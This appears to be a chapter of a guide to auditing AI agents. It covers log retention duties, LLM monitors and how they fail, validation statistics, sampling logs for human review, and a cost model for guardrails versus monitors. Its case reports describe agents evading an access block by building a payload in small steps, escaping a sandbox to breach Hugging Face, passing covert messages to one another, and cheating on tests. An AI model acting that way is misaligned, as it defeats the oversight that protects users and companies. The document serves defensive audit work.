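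Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their record. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that suppliers may forbid customers to log it. A company that can get the reasoning should probably keep it, at least for high-risk actions, but the log should be usable without it because a later model may provide less of it.

### Legal duties to keep logs, and limits on keeping them

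The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the developers' blog mcpblog-dev.pages.dev (2026), the logs must cover events that indicate a risk or a substantial modification, as well as data for monitoring the system after its release and for monitoring its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the organisation that uses the system, to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

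These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. For high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. An agent that buys office chairs probably isn't high-risk, so keeping an audit record would be its owner's choice.

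Six months is also short for an audit, because an auditor testing a control over a full year needs logs for the whole year. Many of the frauds in ACFE's survey lasted a year or more, so a company that deleted entries after six months would often have lost the earliest records of a fraud by the time it discovered it.

Keeping detailed logs can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. An agent's inputs can include customers' names, staff e-mails and medical details. An auditor may need the full text to find a hidden instruction, but keeping every input in full for years creates a large store of personal data that someone could steal or misuse. The AI Act allows data protection law to override its six-month minimum for keeping logs.

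Encryption eases the conflict. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the content of each entry outside the hash chain and encrypt it with its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read no others. The company can also delete the content of an old entry without breaking the chain, since the chain contains only the content's hash and a few details such as the tool's name and the time. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key to every entry in it.

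Hashes can also leak information. If the log contains the hash of a salary, someone can compute the hash of every plausible salary and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which only someone with the secret key can test in this way.

Deleting log data still limits what an auditor can check. The company in the example might keep vendor numbers, amounts, policy decisions and approvers for several years, but the text of e-mails for only a few months. Its auditor could check whether an order from two years ago went to an approved vendor, but not whether someone had used an e-mail to trick the agent into placing it.

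## Machine review of the whole log

A language model can read every entry in a log of a million actions a month, which is too many for people to read. A model used this way is an automated detective control, and researchers call it a monitor, a judge or a scanner.

### From finished session to alert

A monitor often reviews a whole session (everything an agent did on one task) in one pass. Suppose the purchasing agent has finished furnishing a new office.

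1. The harness passes the session's log to the monitor, with instructions that define each category of violation, such as exceeding a spending limit or working around a block.
2. The monitor writes an explanation of anything suspicious and cites the log entries it relies on.
3. It assigns the session a category and a severity.
4. Software stores the minor results and sends the serious ones to a person, immediately if they are bad enough.
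5. That person reads the session, decides whether the monitor was right and takes any corrective action.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking the reviewing model for its explanation before its verdict, because this makes the verdict easier to check. It also recommends requiring the model to cite the log, because models sometimes claim that a log contains something it doesn't. The paper comes from British and American government AI institutes, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, and several other organisations.

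Some checks don't need a model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looks for 11 kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents and uses a model for only four. To find files that an agent deleted without permission, for example, its software compares the files before and after the session. A company could likewise find every order above €5,000 with a simple search and use the model for questions that need judgement.

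### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents that its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the full session, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. Staff see only the sessions it flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

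In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions, of which about 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal of its own. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, though Tarre doesn't say how many. Even with these tests included, fewer than one session in 10,000 raised a moderate alert, few enough for people to investigate.

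In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A guardrail that judged each step separately might have allowed them all. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. Rewording the instructions made such incidents less common but didn't end them.

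The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the miss rate, because the reported cases, like the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, include only what somebody noticed. Misbehaviour subtle enough to escape both the employees and the monitor would go uncounted. If employees had reported 20 incidents (an invented number) and the monitor had flagged all 20, the miss rate would probably be below 14%, provided the 20 were a random sample of all incidents. Reported incidents aren't a random sample, so the miss rate for well-hidden misbehaviour could be far higher.

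OpenAI says it can't yet measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor scored perfectly on tests in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says these tests are easier in several respects than real use. The lack of highest-level alerts is therefore weak evidence that no agent schemed.

Less than 0.1% of the coding agents' traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups. But OpenAI also ran other agents, and in July 2026 some that it was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research work, which includes such tests. An auditor who is told that a monitor covers 99.9% of traffic should ask which agents that traffic includes.

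### What a later review gains and loses

A monitor that reads a finished session has more information than a guardrail has while the session is running. It can see that the agent ordered the same 20 chairs twice, or that a command the agent described as a clean-up emptied a shared folder. It can also use a larger model and reason for longer, because the agent isn't waiting for an answer. Its false alarms take up investigators' time, but they don't interrupt the agent's work.

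A company can also search old logs again with a better model or a new question. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents had left messages for one another on a server meant for distributing software. It searched the reasoning logs of an earlier training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, looking for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate had stayed fairly constant during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. Another search found that agents had probed the surrounding computer systems more often as a training run progressed. OpenAI didn't have to plan these searches when it recorded the logs, but it could do them only because it had kept the agents' reasoning.

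OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it had understood the incident and then revised its monitoring. It gave no false-alarm rate with the claim.

The main drawback of a later review is that it can't prevent the harm it finds. The delay can also be longer than OpenAI's 30 minutes, which start when the session ends. If an agent does harm five minutes into a four-hour session, the review may come almost four and a half hours later.

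People also have to act on the alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

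### How monitors fail

The most direct way to measure a monitor's miss rate is to have people review everything it checked. Zhang, Wang and Lei did this in *Catching One in Five* (2026), using simulated conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. A model graded each conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it had passed. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring faults that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, though people confirmed 23 defects.

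These counts are small, but a later set of 220 conversations shows the reason for the misses. The model wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of them, and 114 of these notes described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. The model could grade the agent only on understanding the request, speaking in the brand's voice and personalising its service, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes under "brand voice". The gate didn't use these grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules, so none of the 125 notes had any effect.

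An auditor would call this a design deficiency, and testing the model alone wouldn't have revealed it. A better test is to plant a violation in the log and check whether an alert reaches the right person under the right category.

Some faults were also harder for the model to recognise, as Zhang and colleagues' ratings show.

| Fault | What a reviewer has to read | How well the model caught it |
|---|---|---|
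| An invented statistic | One message | Medium |
| A reply in the wrong language | One message | Medium |
| An item in the cart that the customer didn't order | Several messages | Low |
| An order placed without confirmation, or a confirmation ignored | Several messages | Very low |
| Losing track of which order the customer is confirming | The whole conversation | Almost never |

The faults at the bottom of the table are the kind that a later review is supposed to be good at finding, but a model that has the whole session may still fail to connect its parts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) also found that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions didn't predict the drop. When the log lacked the information that separated good sessions from bad ones, monitors scored about 50%, the same as guessing,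 however long the session was.

Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting a long log into pieces. This can help, but it can also hide a violation whose steps fall into different pieces. A company could have the monitor read each piece closely and then read a summary of the whole log, though the summary may leave out details needed to detect the violation.

What the agent wrote may also mislead a monitor. METR used AI models to analyse the logs of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its guardrail's classifier for a similar reason, but OpenAI's tests suggest that removing the reasoning usually makes a monitor worse. A company could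 run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person review the sessions where the verdicts differ.

Some sessions may go unreviewed because the monitoring model refuses to grade them or because they are too long for it. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, planned to have Claude Sonnet 5 grade records of agents misbehaving, but it refused too often, so they used a panel of three other models instead. Two of the records were too long for one of those models. A company that doesn't count such sessions as unreviewed will overstate its monitor's coverage.

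The three replacement models agreed only moderately about how badly an agent had behaved. Their Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Slater and colleagues were mainly studying a different kind of tool, a model that invents test scenarios for an agent. In one case, giving that model extra background raised the average score for cheating on coding tasks from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, and a short description of a related test had most of the same effect. A measured rate of misbehaviour can therefore depend heavily on how the measurement is set up. The background went to the model that wrote the scenarios, not to the graders, so the result doesn't show how sensitive log monitors are to context.

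### Checking a monitor against human labels

Before a company relies on a monitor, it needs to know how often the monitor agrees with careful people. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the monitor, sampling sessions from every category it uses, having people label them, and comparing their labels with the monitor's. The people should preferably not know what the monitor decided. If the monitor reports only violations, the sample must also include sessions it didn't flag, or the comparison will show false alarms but no misses.

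Their worked example is a monitor that detects when an agent refuses a task in a cybersecurity test. They first tried searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but agents refused in too many different ways. They then used a model and checked it on 400 samples, which a researcher had labelled. It achieved an F1 score of 0.998, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. (The guide names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 in reporting this result, so it's unclear which model earned the score.)

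Looking through the results, Dubois and colleagues found that some agents had abandoned the task and claimed it was unsolvable, so they changed the definition of a refusal to include this. A score near 1 shows that the monitor applies a definition much as the labeller does, but the definition may still leave something out. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. Deciding whether a user authorised an order is harder, and people may disagree about it.

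It therefore makes sense to check first how well people agree with each other. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had succeeded in each of 100 sessions, and any two of them agreed 89% of the time on average. The majority judged 56 sessions to be failures. The most cautious of four models wrongly passed 2 of those 56, while another passed about 10. An average accuracy score could hide this difference, which matters a great deal if the monitor is meant to find failures.

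Raw agreement is especially misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each one's rate of yes verdicts. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a model's verdicts with those of a rule-based check on whether an agent's tool results supported its answer. The verdicts matched on 77.6% of 1,917 records. The model's verdict was yes on only 6.4% of records and the rule's on 20.9%, so they would match by chance on 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 75.4%, and kappa is only 0.09. In the running example, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about more than 99.99% of actions, but its kappa would be zero.

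More specific instructions may improve a model's agreement with human raters. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model given notes on how to grade each part of a task reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. But the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raised these figures.

Running the monitor twice is a much weaker check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that, on a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a model had 98.2% agreement with itself but only 56.2% with the tasks' own scoring. A model can therefore repeat itself almost perfectly without being accurate, although either the model or the scoring may be wrong in a given case.

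A company should repeat the validation whenever it changes the model, as with a guardrail's classifier. Dubois and colleagues list as open questions how large the sample should be and how much a monitor's accuracy falls as logs get longer. For rare violations, the number of harmful cases in the sample matters more than its total size. If a company plants 100 harmful sessions and the monitor misses 20, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 13% to 29%, and it applies only to violations like the planted ones.

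### The machine-review step of the example

In the running example, a guardrail with full coverage and Anthropic's March error rates let about 996,000 actions run, 17 of them harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor then reviews all of these actions, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 17 | 995,900 |
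| Flagged by the monitor | 14 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 994,900 |

About one flag in 70 is correct, so people still have to check the flags. If they make no mistakes, the company learns of 14 harmful actions it would otherwise have missed, and 3 remain unknown.

The 80% may be too optimistic, because it has to apply to the actions that the guardrail missed. Anthropic's classifier mostly misjudged what the user had agreed to, and a monitor built on a similar model, reading the same request, could easily make the same mistake. If the monitor caught only 40% of the missed actions, it would find about 7.

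The company may also want to estimate how many harmful actions ran in total. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a monitor flags a share *q* of all actions, with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the estimated share of harmful actions is

(*q* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*).

With the figures above, this correctly gives 17 harmful actions. But if the actual false-alarm rate were 0.101% and the company still used 0.1%, the estimate would rise to 29, because false alarms far outnumber real catches. The formula is also no use if the monitor flags nothing, as happened with the food-ordering gate.

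The estimate is steadier if people first review the flags to confirm which are real, and the company then divides the number of confirmed cases by the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches. Fourteen confirmed cases and a miss rate of 20% imply about 18 harmful actions. If the true miss rate were 60%, the same 14 cases would imply 35.

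## Human review of a sample of the log

People can read only a small part of a log that records a million actions a month, so the value of their review depends on how many entries they read and how they choose them. This review is a manual detective control. It is also the main way to check software that reads every session, because a person has to judge the sessions the software passed.

### How many entries to read

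Suppose a share *p* of the entries are violations and a reviewer picks entries at random. Each entry has a chance of 1 − *p* of being harmless, and all *n* entries in the sample are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

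When *p* is small, this is roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

The reviewer also has to recognise the violation. If she recognises only 80% of the violations she reads, 0.8*p* replaces *p* in the formula. An 80% rate may be slightly optimistic, since people in Hossain and colleagues' test caught only 76% of the harmful requests even with the most helpful approval prompt.

| True violation rate | Entries needed if she recognises every violation | Entries needed if she recognises 80% |
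|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

A reviewer who never misses a violation and finds none in 299 entries can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, a sample of that size would contain a violation at least 95% of the time. The length of the log makes almost no difference unless the sample is a large part of it, so 299 entries are about as informative for a million actions as for 100,000.

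A reviewer who finds one violation needs a sample of 93 to say that the violation rate is below 5% with the same confidence as a reviewer who finds none in a sample of 59.

### Sample sizes in financial audits

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic to test whether people followed a control. They first decide what deviation rate they can tolerate, what rate they expect to find, and how much risk they will accept of relying too much on the control. Auditors who put a figure on that risk might choose 5% to 10%, according to the PCAOB. In its example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% deviation rate may accept the control after finding no deviations in 60 items. Two deviations might be too many, because a control that failed 5% of the time would produce two or fewer in 60 items about 42% of the time.

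Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked six large firms what numbers they use for sampling. Of the five that gave figures, four worked at 90% or 90–95% confidence, and the other went as low as 60% for some audits. Tolerable deviation rates ran from 5% to 10%, and the firms typically planned on finding no deviations. The resulting samples contain 22 to 59 items. If auditors find a deviation, they can enlarge the sample, test a compensating control or conclude that the control doesn't work. Two firms said they might double the sample, but another usually doesn't, because it expects to find more deviations. The firms may have changed their policies since 2015.

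Samples of this size would suit questions such as whether employees had a good reason to approve the agent's large orders. They are far too small to show how many harmful actions ran. In a log of 996,000 actions, if 5% were harmful, that would be almost 50,000 actions.

Two other PCAOB rules apply well to logs. Auditors should ideally sample from the whole period, so that a failure that occurred only in August could appear in the sample. If they can't examine a selected item, they should ordinarily count it as a deviation. Likewise, a reviewer who draws a log entry whose text the company has deleted shouldn't replace it with another, since the deleted entries may be the worst ones.

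### Rare violations

In the running example, 17 of the about 996,000 actions that pass the guardrail are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 of these actions has a 1.7% chance of including a harmful one. A company that read 1,000 entries every month would see a harmful action about once every five years.

For a 95% chance, the formula gives about 175,000 entries. This is slightly too high, because the formula allows the same entry to be drawn twice and the sample is a large part of the log. Reviewers who never draw an entry twice need about 161,000. The next table includes the same correction.

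| Guardrail | Harmful actions in the log | Chance that 1,000 random entries include one | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| Both stages of the classifier | 17 of 996,000 | 1.7% | 161,000 |
| Strict first stage alone | 7 of 915,000 | 0.8% | 319,000 |

A random sample finds fewer harmful actions when the guardrail is better, but a clean sample is poor evidence that the guardrail works. The company would get a clean sample about 98% of the time with the two-stage classifier and about 90% of the time with no guardrail. From 1,000 clean entries, it could conclude only that fewer than about 0.3% of the actions were harmful, which still allows for almost 3,000 harmful actions.

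Random samples are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If the agent had begun adding unrequested items to one order in 100, a reviewer who read 299 randomly chosen orders would very probably see an example. She could notice it even if nobody had written a rule against it.

### Single actions or whole sessions

These calculations assume that a reviewer can judge each action separately, but often she can't. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate websites, using tasks in which a booking is harmful only because of facts on two different pages. One page might describe a session at 40 °C, and another might show that such a session would be hazardous for one of the guests. Annotators who saw each page on its own flagged 2 of the 144 pages that appeared only in harmful versions of the tasks and 3 of the 144 that appeared only in harmless versions. They could hardly have done better,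 because no page contained both facts.

It is therefore often better to review whole sessions, even though sampling them is less efficient. Suppose the month's 996,000 actions belong to 20,000 sessions of about 50 actions each, and the 17 harmful ones fall in 10 sessions. For a 95% chance of including at least one of those 10, a reviewer would need to read about 5,200 sessions, or 259,000 actions, compared with 161,000 actions sampled individually. But if she recognised only 20% of harmful actions out of context, she would need to read about 805,000 individual actions for a 95% chance of recognising one. In this example, reviewing whole sessions is better unless she can recognise at least 62% of harmful actions without their context.

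As a compromise, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the few turns before and after a moment of interest. This takes less time, but it would miss an instruction the user gave at the start of a long session.

A company that reads whole sessions must also count each session as one observation, because actions in the same session tend to go wrong together. If reviewers read 20 sessions containing 1,000 actions and find nothing harmful, up to 14% of sessions could still contain harmful actions. The review doesn't show that fewer than 0.3% of actions are harmful, which would require 1,000 independent observations.

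### Reading some parts of the log more closely

One remedy is stratified sampling. The company divides the log into groups and randomly samples each one, taking a larger share from the groups that matter more. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for rare but critical categories, such as conversations with people in a mental health crisis. The company has to correct for the unequal shares when it estimates an overall rate.

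In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) show how the correction works. They studied agents in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. Sometimes an agent's code failed after it had already changed something, and the agent rewrote the code and continued. They wanted to know how often this recovery did harm, such as by placing an order twice.

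1. They found 1,917 candidate cases, 1,403 from models released before 2025 and 514 from newer ones.
2. They drew 100 at random from each group, so the newer models made up half of the sample but only 27% of the cases.
3. Records of the apps' databases confirmed that the failed code had changed something in 145 of the 200 cases, and the outcome was clear in 143 of these.
4. Recovery did harm in 18 of 61 confirmed cases (29.5%) for the older models and 12 of 82 (14.6%) for the newer ones.
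5. A simple average would be 30 of 143, or 21%. They gave each older case a weight of 14.03 and each newer one a weight of 5.14, the number of candidates it stood for, and got 24.6%.

The 95% interval runs from 15.6% to 34.4%, allowing for the possibility that several cases can come from the same run. Even 200 cases give only a rough estimate of a rate this high. Two AI models did most of the labelling, and one researcher reviewed all the harmful cases and some of the others.

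For purchases, a company can also sample by value. Auditors often use monetary unit sampling, in which each euro has the same chance of selection and the auditor examines the order it belongs to. Suppose the agent places 2,140 orders worth €2 million in total, and one fraudulent order accounts for €40,000. A random sample of 149 orders would include the fraud 7% of the time, while a random sample of 149 euros would include it 95% of the time, because it accounts for 2% of the money. This works only when the harm is roughly proportional to an amount in the log, so it would not help find a deleted customer database.

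The simplest way to review the most serious actions is to read all of them. The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to keep these items separate from the sample. All six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed require or encourage this for items large enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement alone. But the company has to know in advance which actions are serious, and an agent may do great damage through an action that nobody listed.

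### Reading what looks suspicious

In risk-based selection, reviewers read the entries most likely to contain violations. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at sessions that ended in errors or came close to a limit, and at tasks the agent finished in suspiciously few steps.

Software can also look for unusual behaviour without a definition of what is wrong. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that summarises each action, groups similar ones, and shows reviewers which kinds are much more common for one agent or task than for others. In one test, 1.1% of the actions were a form of cheating on coding tasks. Reviewers following the tool's order would reach the first such action after about 4 entries, compared with 91 in random order. Across three tests, the tool reduced the reading needed by a factor of 6 to 23.

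The tool also helped Zhong and colleagues discover that agents taking a coding test called Commit0 were copying the answers from the project's history, a problem nobody had reported. After the organisers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

The running example is harder because its 17 harmful actions are unrelated mistakes among a million actions. A reviewer reading in random order would go through about 55,000 entries on average before reaching one of them. A 23-fold reduction would leave about 2,400, which a small team could manage, but Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible group. Their tool is more likely to help after the company updates its agent, when reviewers can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's.

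### Keeping a random portion

A company that reads only suspicious entries can't tell how common violations are, because it never sees the ones its selection method misses. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that flags a recovery when the agent repeats a call it had already completed. About 91% of the rule's flags were correct, but it found only 41% of the harmful recoveries, and only 15% among the newer models. Most of those it missed were deletions and wrong orders, which don't involve repetition. Reviewers who read only the flagged cases would have concluded that agents mainly cause harm by duplicating actions.

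The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with this problem by running two kinds of tax audit. Most audits target returns that look likely to understate the tax due. The IRS also selects about 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling and checks them almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. It leaves the targeted audits out of the part of this estimate that covers misreported personal income.

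Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past random audits to simulate ways of selecting tax returns both to find unpaid tax and to estimate its total. Selecting returns purely by predicted risk found unpaid tax well but gave substantially biased estimates of the total. Adding even a small random portion greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that selects returns randomly but favours risky ones, with a known chance of selection for each return selected. Dividing each result by that chance removes the bias, but the estimate then varies more from one sample to the next.

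The estimate can vary widely from sample to sample when violations are rare. Suppose software flags 400 of the month's 20,000 sessions as risky. Reviewers read all of these and a random 1% of the rest, which is 196 sessions. Each violation in the risky group counts once, while each one in the random group counts as 100. If reviewers find six violations in the risky group and none in the random group, the estimate is 6. A single violation in the random group would have raised it to 106. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single estimate, so the company can say that it found six violations and that there were probably fewer than 300 others.

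When reviewers read the random portion, they spend most of their time on harmless sessions and see private material from people who did nothing suspicious.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing people instead of logs. They worry that staff at the leading AI companies no longer understand the code they are responsible for, because AI now writes most of it. Independent auditors would select research work both at random and by risk, study it, and then question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. If they couldn't explain an important part, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until they could.

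The number of audits comes from the same formula as before.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 1%. This assumes that auditors choose the work at random, that failures are independent, and that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 80% of failures, they would need 21 audits to keep the chance above 99%. The scheme is better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than an isolated one, since 17 audits without a failure would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 16%.

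Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some of the work at random or by stratified sampling and some because of warning signs, such as a drop in human comments on code. Reports would keep the two groups separate. Auditors could normally decide after studying a piece of work that it doesn't need an audit, but they would have to audit any piece drawn at random. Otherwise they could drop cases that looked fine, and the failure rate would no longer describe the work as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the scheme in practice.

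An auditor could similarly test the employees who approve the purchasing agent's large orders by picking 17 recent approvals at random and asking each approver what the order was for and why the price was reasonable. If a quarter of the approvers had clicked without understanding the order, the auditor would almost certainly find at least one of them. The test would reveal approval fatigue that a log of clicks can't show, provided the auditor asked before people had time to forget or prepare.

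### The sampling step of the example

Suppose the company has no software to read its log. As in the example on human approval, 500 actions a month add a vendor or place an order above €5,000, and 20 of these are harmful. This time nobody approves them in advance. The guardrail blocks most of the harmful ones, and about 480 of the 500 actions run. Reviewers read all of those and a random sample of 1,000 other actions from the log, and they recognise 80% of the harmful actions they read.

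| | Actions that ran | Harmful | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vendors and large orders | 480 | 3 | 480 | 2 or 3 |
| Everything else | 995,400 | 14 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The review takes about 16 hours a month at 39 seconds per action, the slowest median time in Hossain and colleagues' test. Nearly all the harm the reviewers find is in the 480 serious actions. For the rest, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3,700 harmful actions ran, when the true number is 14.

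Doubling the random sample would take another 11 hours and lower that limit to about 1,900, which is still more than a hundred times the true number. The company would learn more about the guardrail by spending that time on planted violations. It should still keep the original random sample of 1,000, because it would almost certainly reveal a new kind of failure that affected 1% of the agent's actions, even if nobody had thought to plant it.

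## What each control costs, including harm done before detection

A log audit may be cheap to run, but if it takes a week to find a data leak, the company suffers a week of damage first. A guardrail may stop the leak but waste many hours of employees' time on false alarms. To compare the two, a company has to count running costs, mistakes and harm in the same unit.

### The cost equation

The monthly cost of operating an agent under a given control is

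cost = *R* + *F* × *w* + *N* × (*D* + *g* × *T*).

- *R* is the running cost, such as software and computing.
- *F* is the number of harmless actions that the control wrongly blocks or flags, and *w* is the cost of each.
- *N* is the number of harmful actions that run.
- *D* is the harm each of them does at once.
- *g* is the further harm each does per day until someone stops it, and *T* is the average number of days that takes.

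A guardrail reduces *N*. A log audit reduces *T* but leaves *N* and *D* unchanged.

*T* runs until someone stops the harm, which can be long after a monitor raises an alert. If the monitor flags a leak on Friday evening and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the leak continues all weekend.

### A bad edit and a data leak

Suppose a company's coding agent takes 1,000,000 actions a month, as many as the purchasing agent, and 100 of them are harmful. A guardrail that checks every action, with Anthropic's March error rates, would let 17 of the harmful actions run and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones. A monitor that reads the log instead would catch 80 of the harmful actions on the same day and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

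The prices are invented. Each control costs €2,000 a month to run. After a wrong block the agent usually finds another way, but one wrong block in ten takes 20 minutes of an employee's time. At €60 an hour, the average wrong block therefore costs €2. A false flag takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, which costs €3. Before counting any harm, the guardrail costs €10,000 a month and the monitor €5,000.

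In the reversible case, the harmful actions are bad edits to a program under version control. Restoring the earlier version takes an employee ten minutes (€10). Each day an edit stays in place, colleagues build on it, which adds €5 to the cost of repair. If no control catches the edit, someone notices it after 20 days on average.

In the irreversible case, the agent publishes confidential customer data on a public web page. Each leak does €5,000 of harm at once, because the company has to notify its customers and can't recall the copies that strangers have made. It does another €500 for every day the page stays up, which is again 20 days if no control catches it.

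| Control | Monthly cost if the 100 actions are bad edits | Monthly cost if they are data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | €11,000 | €1,500,000 |
| Guardrail | €11,900 | €265,000 |
| Monitor | €8,000 | €705,000 |
| Both | €15,500 | €134,000 |

For bad edits, the monitor is the best choice, and the guardrail costs more than having no control. For leaks, the guardrail is far better than the monitor, and having both is better still. (The last row assumes that the monitor also catches 80% of what the guardrail misses, which may be optimistic.)

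The guardrail costs €5,000 more than the monitor before counting harm, but it stops 83 actions from running. If everything else about the edits stays the same, it becomes cheaper than the monitor once the immediate harm per edit (*D*) exceeds about €57, which is fairly low. The monitor saves €3,000 a month compared with no control, however much immediate harm an edit does, because all of its savings come from ending the harm sooner.

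Those savings disappear if the review is slow. When the monitor catches bad edits, each extra day before they reach someone who can fix them costs €400. After a delay of about seven and a half days, the company would be better off without the monitor.

The result for edits also depends on the cost of a wrong block. If a wrong block cost less than about €1 instead of €2, the guardrail would be the better choice even for edits. A company can estimate this cost from its own records by counting how often a block leads to a person stepping in.

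The guardrail is worthwhile at far fewer than 100 leaks a month, a rate at which no company would keep running the agent. At these prices, it is better value than the monitor if the agent would otherwise leak data more than about once a month, and adding the monitor pays for itself above about four leaks a month. These figures are averages, and a company that could go bankrupt from a single leak should spend more on prevention than it would based on them alone.

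### Delay and computing

Fixed rules add almost no delay to a tool call. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks each call in several layers. Its rules take about 11 microseconds in all, and writing the decision to a hash-chained log takes less than one microsecond. The layer that uses a language model to judge the call takes 358 milliseconds, more than 30,000 times as long as the rules. Another rule-based tool, *AgentWall* (2026), averaged 0.2 milliseconds, though in only nine test cases.

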